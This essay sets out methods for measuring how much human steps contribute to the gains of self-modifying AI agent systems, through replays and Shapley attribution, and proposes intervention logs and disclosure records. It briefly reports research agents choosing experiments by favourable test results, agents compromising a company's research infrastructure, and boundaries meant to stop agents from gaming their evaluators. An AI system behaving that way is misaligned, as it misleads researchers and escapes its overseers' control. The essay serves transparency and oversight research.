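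The effect of leaving out an abandoned run depends on why it ended. If someone stopped it because the scores were flat, it is a failed attempt, and omitting it makes the method look more reliable than it is. A run that ended because a server failed provides little information about the method. Many cases fall in between, such as a run that crashed after ten poor iterations and nobody chose to resume. Teams can avoid arguments over these cases by counting every run that completed at least one iteration and stating why each one ended.

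### Choosing among finished outputs

People can also leave every run untouched and choose among the results. The AI Scientist-v2, a system that carries out machine-learning experiments and writes papers about them, is not a self-modifying agent, but its best-known test is a clear example. In *The AI Scientist-v2*, Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2025) describe preparing three papers for a workshop at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. The system proposed about 20 ideas, then about 20 more after the researchers changed its prompt to favour practical applications. They chose three ideas, ran the system several times on each and submitted the best manuscript for each. One of the three received an average score of 6.33 out of 10, high enough for acceptance, and the team withdrew it as planned.

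Yamada and colleagues disclose all these choices and state that nobody edited the code, results or text. This supports a claim about who wrote the paper, but it doesn't give a success rate, because people had filtered both the ideas and the manuscripts before the reviewers saw them. The researchers say they wanted to know whether the system could produce at least one acceptable paper, not how often it would. They also say they could have avoided the final choice by submitting every manuscript, but if they were able to pick the better ones, a smaller share would have passed.

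A program can make the same kind of choice by itself. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) tested The AI Scientist-v2 and another research system, Agent Laboratory. Both tended to select experiments with strong results on the test data, even when their training or validation results were weak. The researchers then asked a language model to detect this and three other faults. Its accuracy was 51%, about chance, when it read only the finished papers, and 74% when it also had the logs and code.

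## Estimating how much of the gain the human steps explain

The most direct way to measure a human step is to run the system again without it. For one step in one run,

effect = score of the actual run − mean score of replays without the step

Suppose a run rises from 20% to 50%, and five replays without a particular repair end at 46% on average. The repair then accounts for an estimated four points of the 30-point gain. The run would have gained the other 26 points without it, although some of those may depend on other human steps.

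This estimate includes chance variation in the actual run. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, as the DGM's Polyglot repeats suggest, a single score can easily fall two points above or below the average for the same settings. Extra replays without the step do not remove that error. With five replays, the standard error is 2.3 × √(1 + 1/5), or about 2.5 points, so a four-point effect could be due to chance. To learn what the step usually does, researchers also have to repeat the run with the step in place and compare the two averages.

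The team also has to say what replaces the step. If it withholds a restart, it could end the run with the best agent so far or have a program restart the run an hour later, and these choices can give very different estimates of the restart's effect. It also needs a rule for later interventions. If a replay struggles because nobody made the repair, an operator may be tempted to help in some other way, and the comparison would then be between two kinds of help.

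Every run needs a seed agent and an evaluator, so researchers cannot test a run without either one. They can only compare one seed or evaluator with another, as in the seed-swap tests.

### Why code size and timing are poor substitutes

The size of a change is a poor guide to its effect, so counting the lines that people and models wrote is a weak substitute for replays, even though replays take more resources. *Organon* (Ahmed, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that searches for better programs and revises its own search method along the way. On one programming-contest task, a seven-line edit raised the score by 35%. Edits of up to 20 lines improved the program in 11 of 18 attempts on that task, edits of 20 to 140 lines in 24 of 61, and longer edits in 1 of 11.

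Some new code also goes unused. *SelfSearch* (Yang, Kong and Jo, 2026) describes agents that revise themselves by studying records of their earlier revisions. The agents that ran on GPT models built a tool for reading those records but did not use it on any of 269 test tasks. The tool may still have helped them revise themselves, but its length does not indicate how much, if at all. Line counts also miss interventions such as deleting a lineage or restoring an old save, which add no code.

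Another shortcut is to credit a change with whatever improvement follows it. Ahmed and colleagues report a figure of this kind for 21 tasks:

share after the first revision = (final score − best score before the first revision) / (final score − starting score)

| Task | Attempts before the first revision | Start | Best before the revision | Final | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming contest (AHC008) | 5 | 3.67 million | 3.67 million | 8.88 million | 100% |
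| Speeding up an image model (VGG16) | 4 | 0.97× | 1.58× | 3.29× | 74% |
| Reordering database columns (LLM-SQL) | 3 | 0.676 | 0.711 | 0.737 | 42% |
| Packing 26 circles in a square | 8 | 0.960 | 2.615 | 2.635 | 1% |

On 14 of the 21 tasks, at least 70% of the gain came after the agent first revised itself. However, it did so after a median of four attempts, with up to 100 allowed, so nearly the whole search falls in that period. A system that never revised itself could show a similar pattern. If it made 100 independent attempts, with scores normally distributed around the starting score, and kept the best one, a little under 60% of its expected gain would come after the fourth attempt.

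A low share can also understate how much a step mattered. In circle packing, the first eight attempts closed almost all of the gap, leaving little for any revision to add. But progress later stalled for 17 attempts, until the agent began storing its best arrangement as data for new attempts to start from.

Ahmed and colleagues state that timing does not establish cause. They ran each task once and had no comparison run with revisions switched off. For the same reason, a rise after a human repair does not show that the repair caused it.

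### The DGM with parts switched off

Zhang and colleagues came closer to a replay study with the DGM by starting new runs from the same seed, each with one component removed or changed.

| Version | SWE-bench | Gain in points | Polyglot (50 tasks) | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed agent | 20.0% | – | 14.0% | – |
| Full system | 50.0% | 30.0 | 38.0% | 24.0 |
| Fixed improver | 39.0% | 19.0 | 28.0% | 14.0 |
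| No archive | 23.0% | 3.0 | 14.0% | 0.0 |
| Archive, but always the best agent as parent | 39.7% | 19.7 | 30.0% | 16.0 |

In the fixed-improver version, the seed agent writes every change, even when the code it edits has evolved far from the original. A child may get a better editor and solve more test tasks with it, but it never uses that editor to write the next agent. The fixed-improver version still gained 19 of the 30 points on SWE-bench (63%) and 14 of the 24 on Polyglot (58%).

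The 63% is the share of the gain that the system achieves without a self-changed improver. It should not be read as the human share, because models diagnosed the failures and wrote the changes in that run too. The remaining 37% also depends on human work, because the evolved improver descends from a hand-written seed and follows proposals made in response to a hand-written prompt.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the archive and self-improvement are both essential for sustained progress. Their evidence is stronger for the archive. With a standard deviation of 2.3 points per run, the difference between two single runs has a standard error of 3.3 points. Holding the improver fixed lowered the score by 11 points on SWE-bench and 10 on Polyglot, or about three standard errors on each. Removing the archive lowered it by 27 and 24 points, or more than seven standard errors on each.

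Both comparisons use one run of each version and that rough estimate of the standard deviation. Replacing the full system's 38.0% with 40.7%, the average of its three Polyglot repeats, lowers the fixed improver's share of the gain from 58% to 52%.

The effect of the archive also depends on what replaces it. The archive adds 27 points on SWE-bench compared with a run that keeps only the latest working agent, but 10.3 compared with a run that stores every agent and always builds on the best one. The larger figure measures the combined benefit of keeping old agents and spreading attempts among them, while the smaller one measures only the benefit of spreading attempts. Either figure would be hard to interpret if a paper reported it as "the effect of the archive" without naming the alternative.

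### Dividing a gain between parts that interact

On SWE-bench, removing the self-changing improver lowered the score by 11 points, and removing the archive lowered it by 27. These losses total 38 points, eight more than the whole gain of 30, because each part works better with the other. Without the archive, the improver raised the score by three points at most, since one bad edit damages the agent that has to make the next edit.

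Human steps can also substitute for each other, so testing each one separately understates how much they contribute. Suppose people put a line-range editor in the seed and also mention one in the mutation prompt. If they leave out the editor, the hint leads the run to build one, and if they leave out the hint, the seed still has the editor. Leaving out only one step therefore barely changes the score, though leaving out both could lower it by many points.

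The Shapley value is a standard way to divide a total among interacting parts. Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 for sharing the winnings of a group among its members. It adds the parts one at a time, notes how much the score rises as each one joins, and averages those rises over every possible order. Two parts can join in only two orders. If x is the score with a fixed improver and no archive, the shares for the DGM on SWE-bench are

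archive = ½ × [(39.0 − x) + (50.0 − 23.0)] = 33 − x/2

self-changed improver = ½ × [(23.0 − x) + (50.0 − 39.0)] = 17 − x/2

Zhang and colleagues did not run the version with neither part, so its score, x, is unknown. It should be at least 20, because the seed itself would count as a candidate for best agent. If x is also no higher than 23, which the version without only the archive scored, then the archive's share of the gain is 21.5 to 23 points and the self-changed improver's is 5.5 to 7. If x is 23, the other three points come from whatever all the versions had in common, such as the diagnosis prompt. On Polyglot, the same assumption fixes x at 14, so the archive's share is 19 points and the self-changed improver's is 5.

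On this estimate, most of the gain depends on the archive, which people wrote and the DGM cannot edit. The archive only stores and supplies agents that models wrote, so this does not mean that people produced most of the gain.

The upper limit of 23 may be too low, because a fixed improver cannot damage itself and so might do better without an archive than a self-changing one does. If x were 30, the archive would account for 18 points and the self-changed improver for two. At 34, the improver's share would be zero. One more run, with a fixed improver and no archive, would measure x. Zhang and colleagues estimate that their other two comparison runs, one without the archive and one with a fixed improver, each cost about $10,000 on SWE-bench.

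Random variation between runs adds further uncertainty. If each of the four scores comes from a single run, and the standard deviation between runs is 2.3 points, each Shapley share also has a standard error of 2.3 points. The archive's share is then clearly above zero, but the improver's is only about two to three standard errors above zero.

The Hyperagents results on paper review show an extreme interaction between two parts of the system. Zhang and colleagues found a median of 0.710 for the full system but 0.0 with either a fixed improver or no archive. Removing either part eliminated the entire gain, so the two losses add up to twice the gain. If the version with neither part also scored 0.0, the Shapley value would give each part 0.355, but this even split would mean only that the typical run made no gain with one part alone.

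On robot reward design, the seed scored 0.060, and the median scores were 0.372 for the full system, 0.213 with a fixed improver and 0.116 without an archive. If the missing version, with a fixed improver and no archive, stayed at the seed's score, the archive would account for 0.20 of the 0.31 gain and the self-changed improver for 0.11. The archive again has the larger share, but by a smaller margin than in the DGM.

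The Olympiad grading experiment needs no such assumption, because it tested all four combinations. The median gain was 0.0 with neither evolved half, 0.100 with the evolved task agent alone, 0.620 with the evolved improver alone and 0.630 with both. These results give the task agent a share of 0.055 and the improver a share of 0.575. The split is uncertain, since the confidence interval for the gain with the task agent alone runs from 0.0 to 0.560.

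In the grading experiment, nearly all the credit goes to an improver that earlier runs had rewritten, whereas in the DGM most of it goes to the archive. These results are compatible because every version in the grading experiment had an archive, and the Shapley value assigns no credit to a part that is always present. For the same reason, a study that never varies the seed or the mutation prompt will assign no credit to those human contributions, however much they matter.

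### Why fixed-improver results disagree

SelfSearch is a third comparison, and it uses newer models. Yang and colleagues adapted their seed from the DGM's, including its shell and whole-file editor. Two lineages developed side by side for ten generations, and neither had access to benchmark tasks or scores during the search. One model revised the agents, and a cheaper model from the same family ran them on the tests. The researchers then repeated the search with the seed making every revision. The table gives all scores on a scale of 0 to 100. The SelfSearch figures are averages over the two lineages on 120 SWE-bench Verified tasks.

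| System and test | Seed | Fixed improver | Full system | Part of the gain made with a fixed improver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DGM, SWE-bench | 20.0 | 39.0 | 50.0 | 63% |
| DGM, Polyglot | 14.0 | 28.0 | 38.0 | 58% |
| Hyperagents, paper review | 0.0 | 0.0 | 71.0 | 0% |
| Hyperagents, robot rewards | 6.0 | 21.3 | 37.2 | 49% |
| SelfSearch, GPT-5.6 models | 75.0 | 74.6 | 76.2 | None |
| SelfSearch, DeepSeek-V4 models | 81.7 | 83.8 | 86.7 | 42% |

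One reason for the spread is that the meaning of "fixed improver" differs between systems. The Hyperagents improver does its own diagnosis, so fixing it freezes diagnosis as well as editing. The DGM's seed agent only has to carry out o1's proposals, and the hand-written diagnosis step is the same in both versions.

That step was designed for coding and is much less useful elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues also ran the DGM's fixed-improver version on Olympiad grading, and its median score was still 0.0 after 50 iterations (confidence interval 0.0 to 0.0). The 63% figure therefore depends on a diagnosis prompt that suits the task, just as the customised DGM depended on its rewritten instructions.

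The starting score also matters. On paper review, an improver that misses the answer-format fault makes no measurable progress, whereas on SWE-bench the DGM's seed already solved some tasks, and each useful repair could add a few more.

In SelfSearch, the seed already solved most of the tasks, so the search could make only small gains. The fixed improver scored lower than the full system by 1.7 points with GPT and 2.9 with DeepSeek, or about four and seven successes out of 240 attempts. Differences this small could easily be due to chance. In one of the two GPT lineages, the fixed improver beat the full system, 75.8% to 75.0%. Yang and colleagues say that further work should examine how consistently the gains arise across independent searches.

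Their results also cast doubt on how widely the DGM's archive result applies. For comparison, they ran two searches that did use benchmark scores, one that always revised the latest agent and one that chose parents from an archive. The archive version scored higher in only one of four comparisons, with DeepSeek on SWE-bench Verified (86.4% to 81.8%). In the other three it scored 0.9 to 3.3 points lower.

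Newer models may break their own code less often, which would make older versions less valuable as backups. But each search made only ten revisions, compared with the DGM's 80, so it also had fewer chances to get stuck. An archive could still matter in a longer search with the same models.

In 2003 John Koza, a pioneer of genetic programming (the automatic evolution of computer programs), and his colleagues proposed summing up such results in a single number, the "artificial-to-intelligence ratio". It divides what an automated method delivers by the intelligence that people supply when they apply the method to a problem. An impressive result rightly scores lower if people had nearly solved the problem in setting it up. But neither quantity has an agreed unit, and when the human and automated parts depend on each other, as they did on paper review, there is no single correct way to separate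 them. Replays measure something narrower, the difference in benchmark points between one step and one alternative.

### What a replay study costs

The number of runs depends mainly on how small an effect the study has to detect. A common approximation is

runs per version = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² / d²

Here s is the standard deviation between runs and d is the size of the effect. The value 1.96 sets the usual 5% limit on false alarms, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size d. If s is 2.3 points and d is 2 points, the study needs about 21 runs with the step and 21 without it.

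At $22,000 and two weeks each, 42 full DGM runs on SWE-bench would cost about $924,000 and take 84 weeks if run one after another. Some replays might cost less, because withholding an important step produces weaker agents, and fewer of those qualify for the longer tests. The number of runs needed is also uncertain, since each version would need about 83 if the true standard deviation were twice as large.

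Detecting a five-point effect takes four or five runs per version, but detecting a one-point effect takes 83. A team is therefore unlikely to be able to measure each small repair separately.

Accounting for interactions between steps takes many more runs, because a complete Shapley calculation requires every combination of steps. Two steps have four combinations, and five have 32. At 21 runs per combination, a study of five steps would need 672 runs.

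### Cheaper designs

Moving to a cheaper benchmark such as Polyglot saves the most money. Testing costs at most about $400 per Polyglot run, so 42 runs would cost at most about $17,000, plus the cost of writing the changes. These runs can measure the effect of general steps, such as advice in the mutation prompt, but not the repair of a fault that occurs only on SWE-bench.

Some newer systems are cheap enough to replay on their original benchmark. A complete SelfSearch search cost $4.03 with DeepSeek and $6.52 with GPT. Testing both final DeepSeek agents on the 120 SWE-bench tasks adds about $4, so 42 DeepSeek replays would cost roughly $350.

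SelfSearch also has a human step that would suit such a study. Over several pilot searches, Yang and colleagues refined the text that sets the agents' goal. They read the agents' work and code changes but ran no benchmark tests. They also gave DeepSeek, but not GPT, an extra passage of design guidance. Replays with the first pilot's wording would show how much the refinements added, and DeepSeek replays without the extra passage would show how much the guidance added. A few repeats of the published search should come first, because nobody has reported how much its results vary, and the figure of 2.3 points may not apply to it.

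When a person intervenes partway through a run, researchers can branch from a checkpoint, a copy of the run's state saved just before the intervention, and apply the intervention to only some of the branches. If the person changed the prompt at iteration 60 of 80, each branch repeats only the last 20 iterations, about a quarter of a full run.

Branches also vary less than full runs because they share the same history. If three quarters of the variance between runs arises before iteration 60, the standard deviation between branches is half as large, about 1.15 points. Detecting a two-point effect would then take six branches of each kind. Those 12 branches would cost about as much as three full runs, or about $66,000 on SWE-bench. The cost could be higher, since the better agents found late in a run tend to cost more to test.

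Branching measures only what the intervention did from the state where it was made, and the same change might have done nothing at iteration 10. It also cannot measure the effect of the seed or the original prompts, which influence a run from its first iteration. The branches with the intervention and those without it both have to be new, because comparing new branches with the original ending would again make the result depend on the luck of a single run.

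When people intervened many times, the best first test is to withhold all the interventions together. If the score barely changes, the team can stop and report an upper limit on the interventions' combined effect. Otherwise, it can withhold half of them, then smaller groups, until it finds the ones that affect the score. Withholding one at a time from the start could miss two interventions that have the same effect, because the score would barely change as long as either one remained.

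If even that costs too much, the team can withhold only the steps likely to have had the largest effects, such as a change of model, a rescue from a crash that would have ended the run, or an edit to the code of one of the reported agent's ancestors. The team should choose these steps before seeing any replay scores.

Small studies can still test claims of large effects. If the standard deviation is 2.3 points, comparing two replays that omit a human step with the original run gives a standard error of about 2.8 points. That is too coarse to measure a two-point effect, but precise enough to check whether one repair explains half of a 30-point gain. The two replays would cost about $44,000 on SWE-bench.

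## What to record and publish

Researchers can replay a run without a human step only if someone recorded that step and saved the run's state beforehand. Self-modifying systems already record much of what their programs do. For Hyperagents, Zhang and colleagues released logs of all prompts, tool calls, outputs, code changes, failures and test results. One agent in those experiments also stored dated notes. A note from 1:03 a.m. on January 7, 2026 gives the agent's paper-review accuracy as 52%, worse than before, and another from three minutes later describes the correction. Human actions are rarely recorded in the same detail. Zhang and colleagues state in their safety discussion that people oversaw all the experiments, but they do not list there what the overseers did.

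A record that covers both sides needs eight fields.

| Field | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Fixed boundary | What could the run rewrite, and what could only people change? |
| Seed code and score | Where did the run start, and how good was the starting agent? |
| Prompts, in every version | What did each model read at each iteration? |
| Models and dates | Which models did the work, and when? |
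| Runs started | How many preliminary, abandoned and parallel runs were there? |
| Pruning and reporting rules | How did agents and runs survive, and what scores had people seen when they set the rules? |
| Intervention log | What did people do after the run began? |
| Authorship of code changes | Who proposed, wrote and approved each change? |

### Stating the fixed boundary

An appendix to the Hyperagents paper is a good model for the first field. Zhang and colleagues list what a run may edit within each iteration's time limit: prompts, the code that reads the model's answers, tools, memory, logging, error handling, control flow, and the number and arrangement of model calls. They also list the parts that stay fixed, including the evaluator and the rule for choosing parents, and name the one side experiment in which a run could change that rule. They explain that the boundary protects safety,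 prevents agents from gaming the evaluation and keeps runs comparable.

The statement takes one paragraph, and any team could write its own version. It would be easier to check if it also included file paths and explained how the program enforces the boundary. Elsewhere in the paper, Zhang and colleagues say they ran the agents in containers (isolated software environments) with a restricted workspace and no general access to outside networks. The seed's shell could still access a collection of common Linux and Python packages, and because an agent can install software from it, those packages are also part of what people supplied.

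A boundary statement also needs a sentence about what people did. In the appendix, "fixed" means that the agent cannot change a part, so the description would remain accurate even if a researcher had raised the iteration limit halfway through.

### Versions, dates and abandoned runs

A team should publish the seed's whole repository at the exact version that started the run, including functions the seed does not call. It should also report the seed's score on the final test, the number of times the team ran that test, and the names of the tasks. Zhang and colleagues list the names of all 60 Polyglot tasks they used for training, 10 for a first screening and 50 for the agents that passed it.

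The text that the program sends to the model is a better record of a prompt than the template in an appendix. The DGM's printed prompts, for example, leave out the goals that its designers wrote and its code sometimes assigned. If a prompt changed before the run, the earlier versions also belong in the record, because they may show which failures people had already seen.

Model names need dates because a provider can redirect a name to a newer model without telling users. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, describe the confusion that missing details cause. They found two SWE-bench Verified scores, about ten points apart, for nominally the same model, and still could not decide which to cite after an afternoon with both reports and the benchmark's code. The two teams had used different scaffolds, and the benchmark's maintainers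 had since changed the version label on the official scaffold.

Container labels have the same weakness, since someone can attach an old label to new contents. A *digest*, a short fingerprint computed from the contents, is safer because it changes whenever they change.

For each run on the list, including abandoned ones, the team should give the seed version, the best score and the reason the run ended. It should also give the date it set each pruning and reporting rule. If it later changed a rule, it should publish both versions and say which scores it saw between setting the rule and changing it.

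Authorship has three parts, because different people or programs can propose, write and approve the same change. In the DGM, o1 proposed most changes, the coding agent wrote them and a fixed program admitted the results to the archive. Version-control software stores an author's name with every change, but an agent often works through its operator's account, so human and machine edits look alike. Giving the agent its own account solves most of this problem.

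### The intervention log

Each log entry should give the time, the name or role of the person who intervened, what they had seen, what they changed, why, and the saved states before and after. The table shows three entries from an invented run of 80 iterations, in which each agent attempts 60 coding tasks at ten minutes per task.

| | First entry | Second entry | Third entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | March 3, 09:10, iteration 12 | March 5, 16:40, iteration 37 | March 8, 22:15, iteration 58 |
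| Person | Operator A | Operator B | Operator A |
| Had seen | Test server full after 31 of 60 tests; no scores | Three of the last five agents crashed on badly written tool descriptions; best score 38% | Agent 58 ran out of time on 14 tasks; another job was using the machine; the agent also opens more files than its parent |
| Change | Cleared the disk and reran all 60 tests | Added a sentence to the mutation prompt on how to write tool descriptions | Raised the limit to 15 minutes from now on and reran the 14 tasks |
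| Reason | Incomplete test | Too many wasted iterations | The machine seemed slow |
| Saved states | 12-before, 12-after | 37-before, 37-after | 58-before, 58-after |

The first intervention is neutral because Operator A had not seen the score and repeated the whole test, so the repair could not favour a lucky result. The second helps the run because writing valid tool descriptions was part of the agent's job and the prompt now explains how to do it.

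The third is ambiguous. If the other job slowed the machine, the rerun restored the intended conditions. If the agent was slow because it opened too many files, the longer time limit hid a real fault. Rerunning only the failed tasks could also raise the score but not lower it. The log doesn't show which explanation is right, but someone else could use the saved state to find out, by testing agent 58 on an idle machine with the original time limit.

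The entries don't record whether the intervention helped, because the operator seldom knows this at the time and has a stake in the answer. The entry about what the operator had seen is more useful, because it shows whether the operator made the decision before or after looking at the scores.

People forget these details quickly, so they should write the entry before the run resumes. Later recollection is weak evidence even when a company collects it systematically. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed a risk report that Anthropic had published in February and judged that Anthropic's survey about its use of its own models provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. This was partly because of the sample size, the framing of the survey and METR's earlier finding that such surveys rarely produce well-calibrated answers. A log that a team reconstructs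 at the end of a project would rely on similar judgements, although the survey itself was not an intervention log.

Software can do much of the recording. Whenever a run restarts, the program can compare the current code, prompts, settings and archive with the last saved copy. If anything differs, it can record the difference and wait for the operator to explain it. The operator then only has to add what they had seen and why they acted. A late entry is still useful if it includes the date it was written.

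Keeping these records takes little time. At five minutes an entry, recording Lenat's hundred or so morning sessions with EURISKO would have taken about eight hours, compared with 1,300 hours of computing. Storing every saved state could require more resources, especially if the logs are long, but a team can reduce the storage needed by keeping each file once and then saving only the changes.

### What existing proposals cover

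Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi tested a disclosure form on eight published papers that introduced benchmarks for agents and four that introduced older benchmarks with simple questions and answers. The form has five fields, each scored 0 if the information is absent, 0.5 if it is partial and 1 if it is complete.

| Field | Agent benchmarks | Older benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark version, tasks and grader | 0.56 | 1.00 |
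| Scaffold, tools and environment | 0.44 | Not applicable |
| Model settings | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Cost | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Types of failure, with counts | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Average of the papers' scores | 0.38 | 0.66 |

The scores for agent benchmarks ranged from 0.20, for SWE-bench and one other, to 0.70. None of the eight papers gave the cost of running the models, and none identified its test environment by a digest. The scaffold field, which does not apply to the older benchmarks, scored above the agent average, and leaving it out would lower that average to 0.36, although Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi suggest that the field pulls the average down. They also say a second auditor could reasonably change two or three of the scores. The sample is small, and one person did all the scoring in a single pass.

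They found omissions but no false statements, and concluded that automatic recording would help more than stricter peer review. To show how little code this takes, they extended two existing agents with about 30 lines each. The added code saves a completed form at the end of each run.

The form would still miss most human contributions to a self-modifying run. It has no field for interventions, earlier prompts or abandoned runs, so a team could score 1.0 after restarting a run ten times. It is also designed for one scaffold, whereas a DGM run produces dozens. Teams can submit a fingerprint of the prompt instead of its text, which can prove that two prompts differ but doesn't let readers search the prompt for hints.

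Two other proposals build on AutoResearch, a small public program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. Its agent edits one training script, tests each version for five minutes, and keeps or discards the change. A person writes the agent's instructions in a separate file.

*An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* (Shin, 2026) turns this arrangement into a research protocol at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia. A written "instruction contract" sets the goal, rules and budget. The agent may edit only one script, and a fixed evaluator scores each version. The log has one row per attempt, with the code version, score, description and outcome (keep, discard or crash). After the search ends, the researcher tests the selected script once on data the agent never had.

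Shin tried the protocol on a method for combining forecasts of euro-area economic growth, in three searches totaling 661 attempts. The table compares each final method's typical error with that of a simple average of the forecasts.

| Search | Attempts | Error on the search data | Error on later data |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 232 | 14% lower | 6% lower |
| Second | 228 | 49% lower | 19% lower |
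| Third | 201 | 19% lower | 9% higher |

On the search data, the third method looked better than the first, but on later data it was worse than taking the average. Publishing all three searches and their later results made this failure visible. The two successes are also uncertain, because the later data cover only 36 quarters and the one-sided p-values, 0.18 and 0.13, are not significant by the usual standard.

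The complete contract and log also show how the methods arose. In the contract, Shin asked the agent to tune one existing method and not to combine it with others, but also encouraged "more radical approaches" if progress stalled. As easy gains ran out, all three searches moved beyond tuning. A reader who saw only the final scripts could think the agent did this on its own initiative, but the printed contract shows that Shin had partly invited it.

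Every row of the log describes something the agent tried. Adding a fourth outcome, "human action", would show when each intervention happened relative to the attempts it affected. The protocol also has no place to list trial searches, so a team could refine the contract over several searches and publish only the last version.

He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The AutoResearch Moment*, propose a broader set of documents. Their position paper, which has not been peer reviewed, represents an automated research project as

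A = ⟨O, P, S, E, B, V, C⟩

O is the objective, and P is the file of instructions and permissions. S is the search, E is the policy on what counts as evidence, and B is the budget. V is the procedure for verifying a result, and C is the rule for deciding when a claim is ready for release. Automation takes over much of S, while people remain responsible for the other six. A finished paper leaves out many of their choices, along with discarded branches, silent failures and changes to prompts. The proposed remedy is a bundle containing an objective sheet, program boundaries, a discovery trace, a verification ledger, a provenance bundle and a role map.

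The rule for releasing a claim is a useful addition to a record of code and scores, because a team that never intervenes in a run can still choose favorable results to report. But the formula places human work around the search and has no separate term for intervention during it, such as repairing an agent or deleting a lineage. The paper argues for the bundle but doesn't include a controlled test of it.

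A fourth effort covers the reverse case, AI's influence on human research. In *Towards a Global Reporting Standard for AI Disclosure*, Weaver, McNeice and colleagues (2026) ask researchers worldwide how articles should report the use of AI. Under their draft threshold, researchers should disclose AI use that substantively shapes or replaces human judgement, or otherwise substantively influences the research or its reporting. An influence counts as substantive if a reviewer or reader in the field would reasonably need to know about it, and researchers who are unsure should disclose it. The draft sorts AI uses into 18 kinds of task, from generating ideas to editing text.

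This taxonomy suits a study in which people do most of the work and AI assists. In a self-modifying run, the machine is expected to do the work, so human work needs explaining. A standard for such runs could reverse the threshold and require disclosure when a person substantively shapes or replaces a choice the system was supposed to make. The draft also counts the combined effect of many small uses of AI. Applied to human intervention, the same principle would cover an operator who makes thirty minor repairs.

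Weaver and colleagues also consider requiring a statement from authors who have nothing to disclose. Without one, readers can't tell whether the authors used no AI, considered their use too minor, hid it or never thought about it. A run report with no interventions listed is ambiguous in the same way. One sentence would remove the ambiguity: "Nobody changed the code, prompts, settings, scores or archive between the first iteration and the last." For a run with interventions, the sentence would begin "Apart from the entries in the log".

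The consultation document reports that some people consider it essential for authors to describe oversight in full, while others find this too burdensome. Its sample statements suggest a compromise. One says only that the authors reviewed and edited all AI-generated content. Another, three sentences long, names the author who reran the analyses and explains how that person checked the results. Unlike a general assurance of human oversight, a statement like the second gives readers something to verify.

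### How AI companies count human involvement

Without a shared format, companies measure human involvement in incompatible ways. Anthropic estimates how much of its research and development has reached a given level of automation, using a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). In August 2026, its model Claude "led" 26% of this work, up from less than 1% in February, according to Raj in *AI is now building AI*. "Leads" is AL4, at which the model can complete most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, where the model does large parts of a task under close direction, but none of it reached AL5.

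Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* reports that Anthropic based the ratings on internal work records, including Slack messages. The company acknowledges that no standard method exists and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries risks, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) counts human interventions in individual tasks that its researchers gave to coding agents, and groups the tasks by how long a person would need to do them. Over the previous six months, over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one intervention. An AI classifier judged whether tasks had succeeded, and the analysis left out those with an uncertain outcome.

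OpenAI takes this as a sign that agents still need significant human steering. That may well be true, but the figure does not establish it, because some of the tasks might have succeeded without help. A task with one small correction also counts the same in the figure as a task that a person rescued ten times.

The two companies' figures are compatible, since a person who supervises work that Claude "leads" may also intervene in it. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* gives a much higher figure for a third measure, the share of code that the model writes, and adds that human review has become the bottleneck. One company can therefore report that its model writes 80% of the code, leads about a quarter of the work and does none of it with full autonomy.

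In the invented run, models wrote every change to the agents, so the share of machine-written code is 100%. On OpenAI's measure, the run is a single task with at least one intervention, whether its log has three entries or thirty. On Epoch AI's scale, it would probably be AL4. None of these results would show that Operator B added a sentence to the mutation prompt, though that sentence may have mattered more than anything else people did during the run.

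### Trade secrets and safety stops

Companies have legitimate reasons to withhold parts of a record. Prompts and seed code can be valuable, and publishing private test tasks would spoil them for later use. OpenAI says it will balance transparency about its research against protecting security and proprietary information.

A company can publish the number, types and dates of its interventions, and the number of runs, without revealing its code. An outside evaluator can then inspect the rest. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports that Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several organisations access to internal systems and data comparable to that of its own staff. The company could also publish a cryptographic digest of the log every day, so that an evaluator who later saw the log could check it against the digests. A match would prove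 that nobody had rewritten earlier entries, but not that the operators had recorded everything.

A more serious objection is that disclosure could make operators hesitate to stop a dangerous run, if readers treat "zero interventions" as a mark of quality. In July 2026, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service that ran its training environments after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. People making such a decision should not have to consider whether it will make their experimental record look worse.

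Safety stops belong in the log but not in the headline count of interventions. Anything the operator changes before resuming the run needs a separate entry.

The entry for a stop should also record what happened to the unused computing time. After OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model in August, computing power allocated to that class of model fell by 59% in a week, but increased use by other models offset about 85% of the decline. A research team that stops one run may likewise start another with the same resources, and the list should include the new run.

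Valuing zero interventions also encourages teams to do the human work earlier. A team that repairs the seed and restarts can report no interventions, even though its system received the same help as one repaired mid-run. Readers can see that help if the record also lists abandoned runs and earlier versions of the seed.

### A minimum and a full record

Not every project needs to publish everything. Weaver and colleagues argue that a global standard must not be harder to follow for researchers with limited infrastructure or support, and the same applies here. The minimum version below would fit on a page or two beside the published code. The full version includes enough detail for someone else to replay the human steps in the run.

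| Field | Minimum | Full version adds |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed boundary | A list of editable and fixed parts | File paths, means of enforcement and any change people made to fixed parts |
| Seed | Exact code and its score on the final test | Repeated scores, earlier versions and the reasons for changing them |
| Prompts | Complete text at the start, and every later change by a person | Text sent to each model at each iteration, and versions from before the run |
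| Models and dates | Model versions and the dates of the run | Settings, container digest and the date of each test |
| Runs started | Number of runs, including preliminary and abandoned ones | Seed version, length, best score and reason for ending, for each run |
| Pruning and reporting rules | The rules and when the team set them | Dated files, scores seen beforehand and a list of removed agents |
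| Intervention log | One line for each intervention, or a statement that there were none | Complete entries with saved states |
| Authorship | Any human-written code added to the reported agent's lineage after the start | Who proposed, wrote and approved each change in the archive |

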